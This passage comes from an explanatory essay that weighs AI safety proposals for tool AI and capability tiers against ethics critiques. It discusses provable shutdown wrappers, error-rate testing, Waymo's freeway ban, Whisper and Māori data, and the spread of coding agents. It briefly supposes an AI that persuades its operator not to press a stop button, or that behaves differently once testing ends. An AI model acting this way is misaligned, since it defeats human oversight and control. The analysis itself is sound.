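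This structure lets an auditor see where the argument is weak. Gebru complains that people using Whisper for medical notes don't save the recordings. If this is true of a clinic, the fourth claim is false, and a doctor who doubts a sentence can check it only against memory. The clinic would then need either better software or a more modest overall claim.

People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) cites Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. He thought engineers should calculate risks and a democratic society should decide which to tolerate. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of making that decision themselves,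 and of using terms like "safety case" without the rigour they have in engineering. Aguirre's plan partly answers this complaint, since public authorities would have to approve the safety cases for more dangerous systems.

### What a proof can cover

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. Engineers write the program and the desired property in mathematical language, then show that the property follows from the program. Here is a simplified controller for a robot arm:

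```
repeat:
    if stop_button is pressed:
        cut the motor's power and end
    otherwise:
        move as the AI suggests
```

Once the program finds the button pressed, the AI's suggestions no longer matter. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the AI could be a neural network that nobody understands. Aguirre calls such surrounding programs "wrappers" and hopes engineers will eventually prove properties of AI itself.

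The proof still depends on assumptions that someone has to verify: that the button's wire is intact, that each suggested movement ends quickly enough for the program to check the button again, and that the AI cannot rewrite the program. A person also has to decide to press the button. If the system persuaded its operator not to, the proof would still be correct but would offer no protection.

Engineers have proved important properties of substantial conventional programs, including the core of an operating system. They have proved much less about neural networks. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved properties of small experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For example, they showed that a network would never report "clear of conflict" if another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated distances and speeds. Each network had only 300 artificial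 neurons, five numbers as input and five possible pieces of advice as output. The narrow task kept the calculation manageable and gave the researchers an exact statement to prove.

AI has become far better at writing computer-checkable proofs since Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025, so his hope of proving things about longer programs looks more realistic. But people still have to specify what to prove. There is no known proof that a leading general-purpose model always answers truthfully or never helps a criminal, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "truthfully" or "helps" that covers everything people ask. A proof based on a poor definition could give people false confidence.

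Khlaaf had criticised both of Aguirre's methods two years before he proposed them for tool AI. She argues that formal verification doesn't yet transfer to machine learning, because engineers design how a model learns, not what it learns. She also objects to borrowing failure rates from hardware. An electrical switch wears out at a somewhat random time, so an engineer can test a thousand switches and predict how long the next will last. Software doesn't wear out. A design fault produces an error whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, and every copy has the same fault.

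This is a good objection to treating a model like a switch, but it doesn't rule out measuring how often people will meet a fault. Even if the software is predictable, nobody knows which recordings doctors will make next week. A tester can run the software on recordings chosen at random from the same clinic and estimate how many of next week's it will get wrong.

### Three thousand clean transcripts

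Suppose a tester checks n recordings chosen this way and finds no invented text in any of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
p is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small
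```

If a tester finds no failures in 3,000 transcripts, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1% (3/3,000), because a higher rate would produce a run without failures less than 5% of the time. The tester then has a number and a reason to believe it, which is close to what Aguirre asks for. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a failure.

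The calculation assumes the trials are independent. A tester learns much less from three thousand clips cut from a hundred phone calls than from three thousand clips that each come from a different call, because clips from one call share a speaker, a microphone and background noise. For a similar reason, Zolkepli put all the clips from each recording in either the training set or the test set.

It also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for clips that made a speech model fail in obvious ways, either by repeating itself many times or by writing words where nobody was speaking. The model failed in these ways on one of 8,000 clips of carefully read speech and on 4,376 (54.7%) of 8,000 clips of noisy YouTube audio.

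A company that tested this model on 3,000 clips of read speech would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures. If it saw none, it could announce a failure rate below 0.1%, which would be true for read speech. But if 1% of its customers' recordings resembled the YouTube clips, the overall rate of these failures would be about 0.56%, more than five times the announced limit, and nearly all of them would affect the same few customers.

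The best statistical reason for giving a system a defined scope is that testers can sample the inputs it will receive. A clinic can study its recordings and test the system on a random sample of them. The maker of a general-purpose system doesn't know what people will ask next year, and the requests may change as soon as customers discover a new use. Even if the maker knew every task, 3,000 trials divided equally among a hundred tasks would leave 30 for each. If the system never failed, the tester could say only that the failure rate for any one task was below about 10%.

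Repeated trials are also a poor way to assess the risk Aguirre fears most, which is people losing control of a superintelligent agent. A laboratory can't release such an agent three thousand times and count the failures, since the first one might be a catastrophe for everyone. Testers also couldn't assume that the agent would behave the same way once it realised the trials were over. That explains why Aguirre puts so much hope in proof, while people worried about transcription or medical images can learn a lot by counting errors.

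### Narrow systems that fail and general models that pass

A defined task doesn't guarantee that the tests will resemble actual use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a program, made by the health-records company Epic, that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had a very specific task and seemed accurate in internal tests, but it did far worse in hospitals. Te Hiku's language specialists found a similar gap when their transcription model began misspelling northern speakers' words even though its overall score had improved.

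These cases show that a defined scope is not enough, but it is still useful. Because Epic's program did one job, researchers could compare its warnings with what happened to the patients. Hospitals could then check how their patients differed from those in the original tests. By contrast, if a general-purpose chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, its maker may reply that it never offered the chatbot as a lawyer.

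General-purpose models are a harder problem for Gebru and Torres, because people can test them for one particular use. The 3/n calculation does not depend on how a system was built or what else it can do. If a hospital runs 3,000 of its own recordings through a general-purpose model and finds no invented text, it has the same evidence as it would have for a specialised model. Khlaaf's proposal to assess every intended use depends on being able to test a system for one use at a time. A system sold without a defined scope can therefore gain one when a customer decides how to use it.

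The hospital's evidence would apply only to that use and that version of the model. Whisper's outputs changed substantially between May and December 2023, and although they improved, another update could make them worse. The hospital would need to repeat the test after each update or keep using the old version. It would also have to stop staff from using the model for untested tasks, such as calculating a child's dose.

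Some safety researchers also worry about relying on general scores. Computer Weekly quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio, as warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a general-purpose model will be in the real world. Gebru and Torres would probably agree, but would ask why companies sell such models before closing the gap.

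Aguirre's proofs are also limited, because the properties that engineers can prove most easily have little to do with whether a system's answers are right. A clinic could buy a transcription program with a flawless proof that anyone can shut it down, and the program might still add an illness to a patient's notes. The staff would have to notice the error before they knew to shut the program down. Conversely, a low error rate would not show that people could stop an autonomous system that had begun to do something dangerous. Aguirre expects people to judge passive systems' answers for themselves, but they can do so only if they have something to check the answers against.

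## Which systems pass both tests, only one, or neither?

Nine systems, most of them already in use, show where the safety and ethics proposals agree and differ. Karnofsky's safety test is whether a system only reports to people or also acts. Aguirre's is whether it avoids being highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. The ethics test is whether the system has a defined task, whether its builders know who will use it and where, whether they chose the data carefully and obtained it fairly, and whether the people it affects benefit.

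A dagger (†) in the table marks an answer that a supporter of the proposal has given about that system or that kind of system. The other answers are inferences from the definitions, and supporters might dispute them.

| System | Reports or acts? | Avoids the triple intersection? | Defined task? | Known users and setting? | Curated, fairly obtained data? | Benefits those affected? | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
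| AlphaFold | Reports | Yes† | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Probably | Both |
| Te Hiku's speech recogniser | Reports | Yes | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† | Both |
| Chatbot that only answers | Reports | Yes†, if hard to convert | No† | No | No† | Disputed | Safety only |
| Scientist AI | Reports | Yes, if hard to convert | No | No | Not specified | Unknown | Safety only |
| Driverless taxi | Acts | Yes† | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Disputed | Aguirre's test, not Karnofsky's; ethics disputed |
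| Pretrial risk score | Reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Safety only |
| Police face recognition | Reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not | No† | Safety only |
| Drug-discovery model | Reports | Yes†, with supervision | Yes | If access is limited | Depends on the developer | Yes, unless misused | Both, if access is limited |
| General coding agent | Acts | No | No | No | No | Disputed | Neither |

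None of the nine systems passes the ethics test but fails Aguirre's. A system with a defined task is usually narrow, and a narrow system can't be in the triple intersection. A program that replicates and evolves could be an exception, because Aguirre would ban it even if it had a clear task and known users.

### AlphaFold and Te Hiku's recogniser

AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of building blocks, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. A biologist then decides whether to test the prediction in a laboratory, base a drug on it or ignore it. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre counts such scientific models among the AI already well inside his Gates.

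The ethics verdict is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape, so the task has right answers. In 2020 the organisers of a scientific contest tested AlphaFold on shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. DeepMind trained the program mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measurements that scientists had submitted for others to use. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that her field, computer vision, includes recognising plants and finding tumours as well as surveillance. Predicting protein shapes is more like the first two.

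AlphaFold would do less well on the ethics test if the test required everything that Te Hiku does. The scientists who supplied the measurements had no power to delay or withdraw the program, and DeepMind belongs to one of the largest companies in the world. But DeepMind published about 200 million predicted protein structures for anyone to use, which returned much of the benefit to biologists.

Te Hiku's recogniser, Gebru's example of what she wants, is an easier case for both sides. It is narrow and passive, and it may count as weak because it gets about one word in ten wrong. The people who build it overlap with the people it serves. Leoni and colleagues report that nine of the eleven people on the station's data science project are Indigenous.

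The station's staff also write their own tests. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, they complain that the recordings and texts commonly used to score general-purpose AI contain grammatical and spelling errors, poor pronunciation and a limited vocabulary. A model could score well on such material by reproducing mistakes that learners of Māori would then copy.

### Systems that answer any question

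A chatbot that only answers questions passes Karnofsky's test, whatever people ask it. It also passes Aguirre's test, provided nobody can easily make it act, because he encourages companies to build passive oracles. Gebru rejects it because of its undefined task and its data.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre worries about material "customized to be compulsively consumed by a single person" and wants AI assistants to have a duty to put their users' interests first. Suppose someone asks a passive chatbot which loan to take, and one of the lenders pays the chatbot's maker for each new customer. The chatbot could do real harm by giving bad advice, even though it takes no action itself. It would still be tool AI, and Aguirre would deal with the bad advice through separate rules on manipulation and loyalty.

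Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed system for estimating how likely an answer is to be true, gets the same two verdicts. The ethics verdict is an inference. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that Gebru and Torres consider a system hard to test if its makers advertise it as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Scientist AI would not act, but its learning would still be universal, so the same objection probably applies.

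The system's designers could reply that its task is more exact than a chatbot's. Testers could collect a thousand statements to which it gave a 90% probability and check whether about nine hundred were true. This test would work only on questions people can already answer, and a system that did well on those might do badly on the unsolved scientific problems its designers have in mind. The designers also don't say which scientists would use the system or who would be able to stop it.

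A version limited to one task might pass both tests. For example, a hospital could use a copy only to check whether an automated pharmacy was about to dispense a dangerous combination of drugs. That copy would have a defined task and known users, and it could be tested on the pharmacy's past records. Gebru might still object to how the developer obtained the data that gave it general knowledge.

### Driverless taxis

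Karnofsky's and Aguirre's tests give different results for a driverless taxi. The taxi decides what to do and does it without a driver, so it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Aguirre cares more about how narrow the job is. According to TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he cited self-driving cars and AlphaGo as systems that already have considerable autonomy within narrow domains. An expert-level driverless taxi would fall in his tier 2, which he would permit with an approved safety case. Karnofsky might not object to the taxi either, since he was arguing about machines that could plan anything.

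The taxi would pass Karnofsky's test only if a person made the final decisions, and this could make it less safe. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety research institute IIHS, describes cars already on sale that steer and brake by themselves while a driver watches. Drivers lose concentration because watching is monotonous, and many trust the system too much, so their approval of its decisions would be a weak safeguard.

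Waymo has far more evidence about its driverless taxis than most makers of autonomous systems have about their products. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas.

The IIHS study reached a similar conclusion with less data, about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall. By city, it ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

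Yet in November 2026 California banned the same taxis from its freeways over trouble with lanes closed for construction. In June, Waymo had recalled more than 3,800 cars to fix their software after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway work zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to get past police who were slowing traffic.

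California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips took effect on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles acted because the cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrections, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once over the closed lanes and once because the cars didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It had already solved one problem and was still working on the other.

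The good crash record is consistent with the ban. Waymo says the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have affected a crash rate, even if they frightened a construction worker. The human crash figures Waymo uses for comparison also leave out freeways. The 82% is therefore good evidence about city streets but little evidence about freeways, where the problem arose.

The taxi's narrow scope was useful for Aguirre's purposes here because officials could bar it from one kind of road and leave the rest of the service running. They would find it much harder to withdraw a chatbot's permission to give medical advice, for example, since medical questions come up in conversations about other things.

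The taxi also does fairly well on the first of the ethics questions. It has a clear task and operates in known cities, although its cameras inevitably film people in the street who never agreed to it. Whether the people affected benefit depends on what the taxi replaces. Waymo's taxis appear to injure far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human-driven cars do. But *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Fitzgerald, 2026) objects to this comparison, noting that drivers die at ten times the rate of people using public transport and arguing that investing in public transport would save more lives with fewer side effects. Gebru's emphasis on the people a system serves suggests asking a neighbourhood whether it wants taxis or buses, which an engineer who has already agreed to build a taxi is unlikely to do.

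### Risk scores and face recognition

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or get arrested again if released before trial. The judge sees the score and decides whether to release the defendant. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that tools for predicting crime risk mostly use decades-old statistical methods and a small number of features chosen by hand. Such a tool is narrow and passive, and needs hardly any computation.

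It also seems to have a defined task, known users and a known setting. Critics object to what it measures and what courts do with it. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show whom the police arrested. Suppose in each of two neighbourhoods, ten of every hundred released defendants commit another offence. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch eight of the ten, while in the second they catch four. A program trained on the arrest records would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. A tester who compared its predictions with later arrests would find the predictions accurate.

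The conditions about data and benefit catch this mistake, but Gebru and Torres's demand for a defined task doesn't by itself, because "predict the next arrest" is a definite task. A court would learn from the documentation that the labels came from arrests, and defendants from the first neighbourhood could object that the score counted heavy policing against them. Better data wouldn't satisfy every critic, though, since some think it wrong to jail a person because of what other people with similar records did.

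In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre also gives judicial matters and life-and-death decisions as examples of "inappropriate automation", where AI may violate moral or legal principles even if it works. He would extend existing law to handle them. A score that informs a judge could therefore be tool AI, and he might still want a court to restrict it.

Police face recognition is the clearest case of a narrow tool that an ethicist rejects. Gebru listed it for the AI Now Institute among the "bad things" in computer vision, along with programs that recognise people by their walk. A typical program compares a picture of an unknown person with a collection of photographs and lists the most likely matches. The program only supplies information, and an officer decides whom to question.

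Part of the objection is about accuracy. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The result made people much more suspicious of claims about average accuracy, although guessing gender is a different task from matching faces.

How people use a matching program also changes how often its errors matter. A program might wrongly match two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. If a phone uses it, a thief who holds the phone up to their face has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it, because the program makes only one comparison. If police use it to search a million driving-licence photographs for someone who isn't among them, they should expect about ten wrong matches. All ten would look plausible to an officer, because the search returns faces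 that resemble the suspect's.

A perfect face-matching program would remove this problem but make another one worse, because police could follow everyone who attended a protest. Aguirre also worries about governments using AI to maintain their power, but his three properties don't measure that danger. The program needs little generality and no autonomy to be useful to an oppressive government, which already employs people to make arrests.

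### A medicine model that could suggest poisons

A drug-discovery model proposes molecules that might treat a disease. To be useful, it has to learn something about which molecules harm people, for example by damaging the liver. Someone with bad intentions might use the same knowledge to look for poisons, even if the model is narrow, passive and trained on carefully selected data.

Aguirre discusses the general problem in Keep The Future Human. A rich criminal can already try to hire a team of chemists, but chemists are hard to find and most would refuse. AI could supply some of their skill without their reluctance. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can check who is using it and refuse dangerous requests. Those checks disappear once anyone can download the model, so Aguirre wants strict limits on what companies may publish.

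Gebru's conditions lead to a similar policy for a different reason. A well-scoped medicine model has known users, such as chemists at particular laboratories, and a known purpose. If people could download it anonymously, no one could guarantee either. She doesn't discuss this case in her interview, so her approval is an inference. The data would also have to meet her standard, which might be difficult if a company had used patients' records without asking them.

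Ethicists and safety researchers might disagree about openness. Ethicists want outsiders to know what went into a dataset, while a safety researcher might not want strangers to read a list of the most poisonous molecules in it. They could probably settle this by publishing where the data came from and who consented, and showing the dangerous parts only to inspectors.

### A general coding agent

Coding assistants used to suggest a few lines that a programmer could accept or delete. A coding agent can open files, change them, run the program and try again when something breaks. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent that lets a user set a goal. The agent keeps working until it determines that it has reached the goal or used up its budget of computation.

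This is plainly an agent in Karnofsky's sense. Aguirre's classification is less clear, because he gave advanced coding assistants as an example of tool AI in 2025. An assistant whose every change a programmer reviews may still qualify. But an agent built on a leading general-purpose model can complete long tasks with little oversight, match experts at a good deal of programming, and work on almost any subject for which people write software. By Aguirre's definitions, it has all three properties and would need the guarantees of tier 3. A budget limits how long the agent works, but not what it may do in that time.

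Ethicists would object to much the same features in the agent as in chatbots. The task "write software" covers both a recipe website and a system for deciding who gets housing benefit, and the agent's makers don't know which one a customer will ask for. Companies also trained these models on enormous amounts of public code without asking most of the programmers who wrote it. The agent is better than a chatbot in one respect, because a customer can often run a program and see whether it works, but this doesn't help people applying for housing benefit if the customer chose the wrong rules.

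The coding agent also makes the chatbot's pass less secure. According to Willison, OpenAI seems to have built the goal feature mainly from two prompts that the software automatically adds at the end of the model's turn. This closely resembles the small outer program that Tallinn described in 2011. Codex could already take actions before the feature was added, but the feature suggests that someone with a capable general model and the right tools needs to write very little to make the model continue by itself. If the conversion is that easy, the model behind an answer-only chatbot could belong in tier 3 too.

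### Who would own the parts?

Drexler's services and Gebru's federation of language organisations both combine limited systems to give customers broad coverage. The two proposals differ on how far that coverage should reach and who should be in charge of extending it.

Drexler's services could produce a translator for a new language quickly, without involving any organisation run by its speakers. In Gebru's federation, the speakers would first need their own organisation. The other members could give it data and computing power, but customers might have to wait years.

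Drexler accepts a collection of systems that eventually covers practically every task. Gebru wants wider coverage mainly so that small organisations can compete. She told the AI Now Institute that she thinks specific tools are right for every field, not only languages, but she didn't suggest connecting them all into a general system.

Drexler's definition of a service also doesn't depend on who owns it, so the planner, the translator and the tester would each still be a service if a single company owned all three. That arrangement would defeat Gebru's purpose, because organisations like Te Hiku could no longer refuse a customer.

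Whoever ran the federation's shared interface could gain power over its members. Customers would deal with the interface instead of the members, so its operator could decide which member got the work and at what price. Drexler's planning service would be in a similar position. The members of Gebru's federation could reduce the danger by owning the interface jointly, although she hasn't described how they would make decisions.

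Aguirre is closer to Drexler on design and somewhat closer to Gebru on ownership. In *Keep The Future Human*, he admits that joining separate parts may take more engineering than training one enormous network, but argues that a limit on computation would make the separate parts more practical. He also suggests spreading power through public AI developers or nonprofit ones such as Mozilla.

### When similar programs get different verdicts

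The cases so far suggest that safety verdicts depend mainly on what a system can do, while ethics verdicts also depend on where it came from and how people use it. If that is right, two copies of one program should sometimes get the same safety verdict and different ethics verdicts. The face-matching program, for example, is equally narrow and passive on a phone and in a police database, but the phone's owner chose to use it, while the people searched in the database had no choice.

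Whisper is a real test of whether origin matters by itself. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). Four people working on Te Hiku's language platform criticised it in an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the essay's main questions in a blog entry of the same title: where the Indigenous data had come from, and "who gave them the right" to build on it and release the result.

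According to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the essay, Te Hiku then trained Whisper further on its own Māori recordings. The improved version made far fewer errors and added punctuation, but Te Hiku still said it wouldn't use such a model in production. The refusal can't have been about scope, because the improved Whisper would have had the same users and the same job as Te Hiku's own recogniser. Te Hiku objected to the recordings OpenAI had originally used to train Whisper.

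A similar complaint appeared on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell asked the maintainers to work with Māori people on how their data could be used, and to retrain the models without Māori if the training data had included it. Someone pointed out in reply that this version of Whisper handled only English. The request still shows a concern beyond the quality of the transcripts, because retraining a multilingual Whisper without Māori would have made it worse at the language.

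Under Aguirre's definitions, Whisper would stay in the same tier regardless of whether the speakers consented or where the recordings came from. This fits one half of the hypothesis, but the other half, that safety verdicts depend only on what a system can do, is too simple. Aguirre would treat a drug-discovery model behind a company's access checks differently from an identical copy that anyone can download, because he also considers who can use a model and whether anyone can stop a dangerous request. Human control also depends on whether people still make the decisions, which can change even if the model doesn't.

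Aguirre also considers training history, since he counts computation and reserves the narrow exemption for systems built for a limited set of tasks. He uses that history to estimate what a system might be able to do, while Te Hiku uses it to decide whether OpenAI had a right to build the system. If OpenAI had asked permission to use all 1,381 hours, Whisper would be in the same tier, but Te Hiku would have had one less reason to refuse it.

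## Do tools stay tools, and do narrow systems stay narrow?

A verdict on any of these nine systems applies only until somebody changes the system, and there are often good commercial reasons to do so. An assistant that recommends flights is worth more if it also buys the ticket, but that removes a limit on autonomy that Karnofsky and Aguirre rely on. Similarly, a program that types up a doctor's dictation is worth more if it also drafts the referral letter, but then it loses a limit on scope that Gebru relies on.

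### Why agents might beat tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay the writer Gwern first published in 2016, makes the main case that tools won't stay tools. Gwern argues that people will keep turning them into agents, because agents are worth more money and because acting makes an AI more capable.

The economic argument is mainly about speed, since a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. Suppose an AI spends 50 minutes writing a piece of software and a programmer spends 10 minutes checking it. If engineers make the AI ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes instead of 60, so it goes only four times as fast. Even an AI that worked instantly would make the job just six times as fast, because the checking would still take 10 minutes. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

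```
speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)
```

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes, and s is how many times faster the AI becomes. However large s gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h. Gwern's example is a share-trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program could at most double the speed of the whole process, and a rival firm could overtake it by running its own program without a supervisor.

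The person can also become the least reliable part of the system. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players chose among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People who only approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to judge them. This is a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, because the human safeguard it relies on gets weaker as the tool gets better.

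The other half of the essay is about learning. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It got beyond that level only by playing against itself, which produced positions that weren't in those records. Gwern also imagines a dataset of random robot-arm movements. It would probably contain no successful grip, so a program that only studied the dataset could never learn to pick things up. A program that controlled the arm could test the most promising movement and learn from the result.

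Gwern defines actions broadly, though, to include a network's choice of which words in a sentence to concentrate on, or how long to work on a hard question. Karnofsky's tool could do both and still leave the decision to its user. The learning argument is therefore a strong reason to let systems act during training, but a much weaker reason to let the finished system act. AlphaGo's moves would be just as good if it only suggested them to a human player. Bengio and his colleagues would still object to a general tool trained by acting, because they think goals come from such training.

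Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. The agent can choose to only answer, as a tool does, and it can do better whenever acting helps. But the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It describes the best possible agent, and the agent a company can build this year may be worse than a good tool.

### From answering to acting

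When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only answer. Developers turned models like it into agents largely by adding ordinary software. In what engineers call tool use, the model writes a request, such as a web search or a command, in a format that another program recognises. That program carries out the request and gives the model the result. Repeating this produces an agent:

```
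repeat:
    reply = model(goal, record)
    if reply requests a tool:
        result = run_tool(reply)
        add reply and result to record
    otherwise:
        show reply to the user and end
```

The model still only produces text. By the spring of 2023, hobbyists had published such programs, including Auto-GPT, but these often got stuck repeating the same steps. Reinforcement learning made the loop much more reliable. Developers let a model attempt a task many times and reward the attempts that succeed, for example when the software it wrote passes its tests. This method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

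In March 2025 Aguirre still thought autonomy lagged behind the models' other abilities, but he noted that companies had nicknamed 2025 the "year of the agent". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since measured how quickly the gap closed. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model runs.

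In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for the next version, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold at METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months.

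These numbers are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Early progress up to half an hour was therefore easier than it seemed. This doesn't explain the growth in 2026, all of which was well above half an hour. METR itself says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure" in the full title of its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

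METR's figures measure what models can do in a test with nobody interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much independence people actually allow when they use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' increasing trust in the agent also contributed.

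Users' settings changed in the same direction. Claude Code normally asks for approval before each action. New users switched off all these requests in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They still supervised it, but had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong. This works for code that somebody can restore from a backup, but it wouldn't work for an email that has already gone out.

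By late 2026 an agent didn't need a person to start it. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains how to build one that sleeps until something happens, does some work, saves a record and goes back to sleep. Developers add five parts to the usual agent loop: an inbox for events, timers, a memory, permissions and an outbox for results. The inbox can be little more than a database table and a program that reads from it. For example, a customer's complaint might wake the agent at three in the morning, and it could prepare a refund before anyone at the company was awake. The guide attributes the recent interest in such agents to lower costs and to the models' better judgement about when to check with a person.

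### How well did the predictions do?

Gwern's economic argument has held up well in software. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many instead built software to keep track of the agents. Human attention is now the slowest step, as Amdahl's law predicts. Anthropic sells agents and uses them far more than most companies do, so it is an early case and not a typical one.

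The learning argument has held up well where success is easy to check. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large part of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning. November's figures showed no slowdown yet. But the evidence doesn't support Gwern's claim that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task with no answer key, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models' breadth also came first from predicting text, the kind of learning Gwern associated with tools.

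Results from real work are more modest too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts implied that by September 2026 a leading model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's own work (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). The comparison relies on converting one kind of score into another, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but gaps this large are unlikely to come from the conversion alone. These gaps give employers a good reason to keep checking. Gwern had allowed for this, expecting people to prefer agents "unless they’re considerably worse".

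Karnofsky wrote that tool-AGI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Eleven years later, in the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant credited him with roughly foreseeing chatbots, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning them into agents as fast as possible. That judgement is fair. The first widely used general-purpose models were tools, as Karnofsky expected. He was also right that programmers can separate calculation from action, since the loop that turns a model into an agent is a separate program.

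Hobbyists joined the two within months, whereas he had wrongly expected people to wait until they were very confident it was safe. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that this was easy partly because telling such an agent what to do was, with some caveats, about as hard as writing the request in plain English. Yudkowsky had listed understanding the request among the parts of a tool that nobody knew how to make. Once chat models could do it reasonably well, they made tools more useful and agents easier to build.

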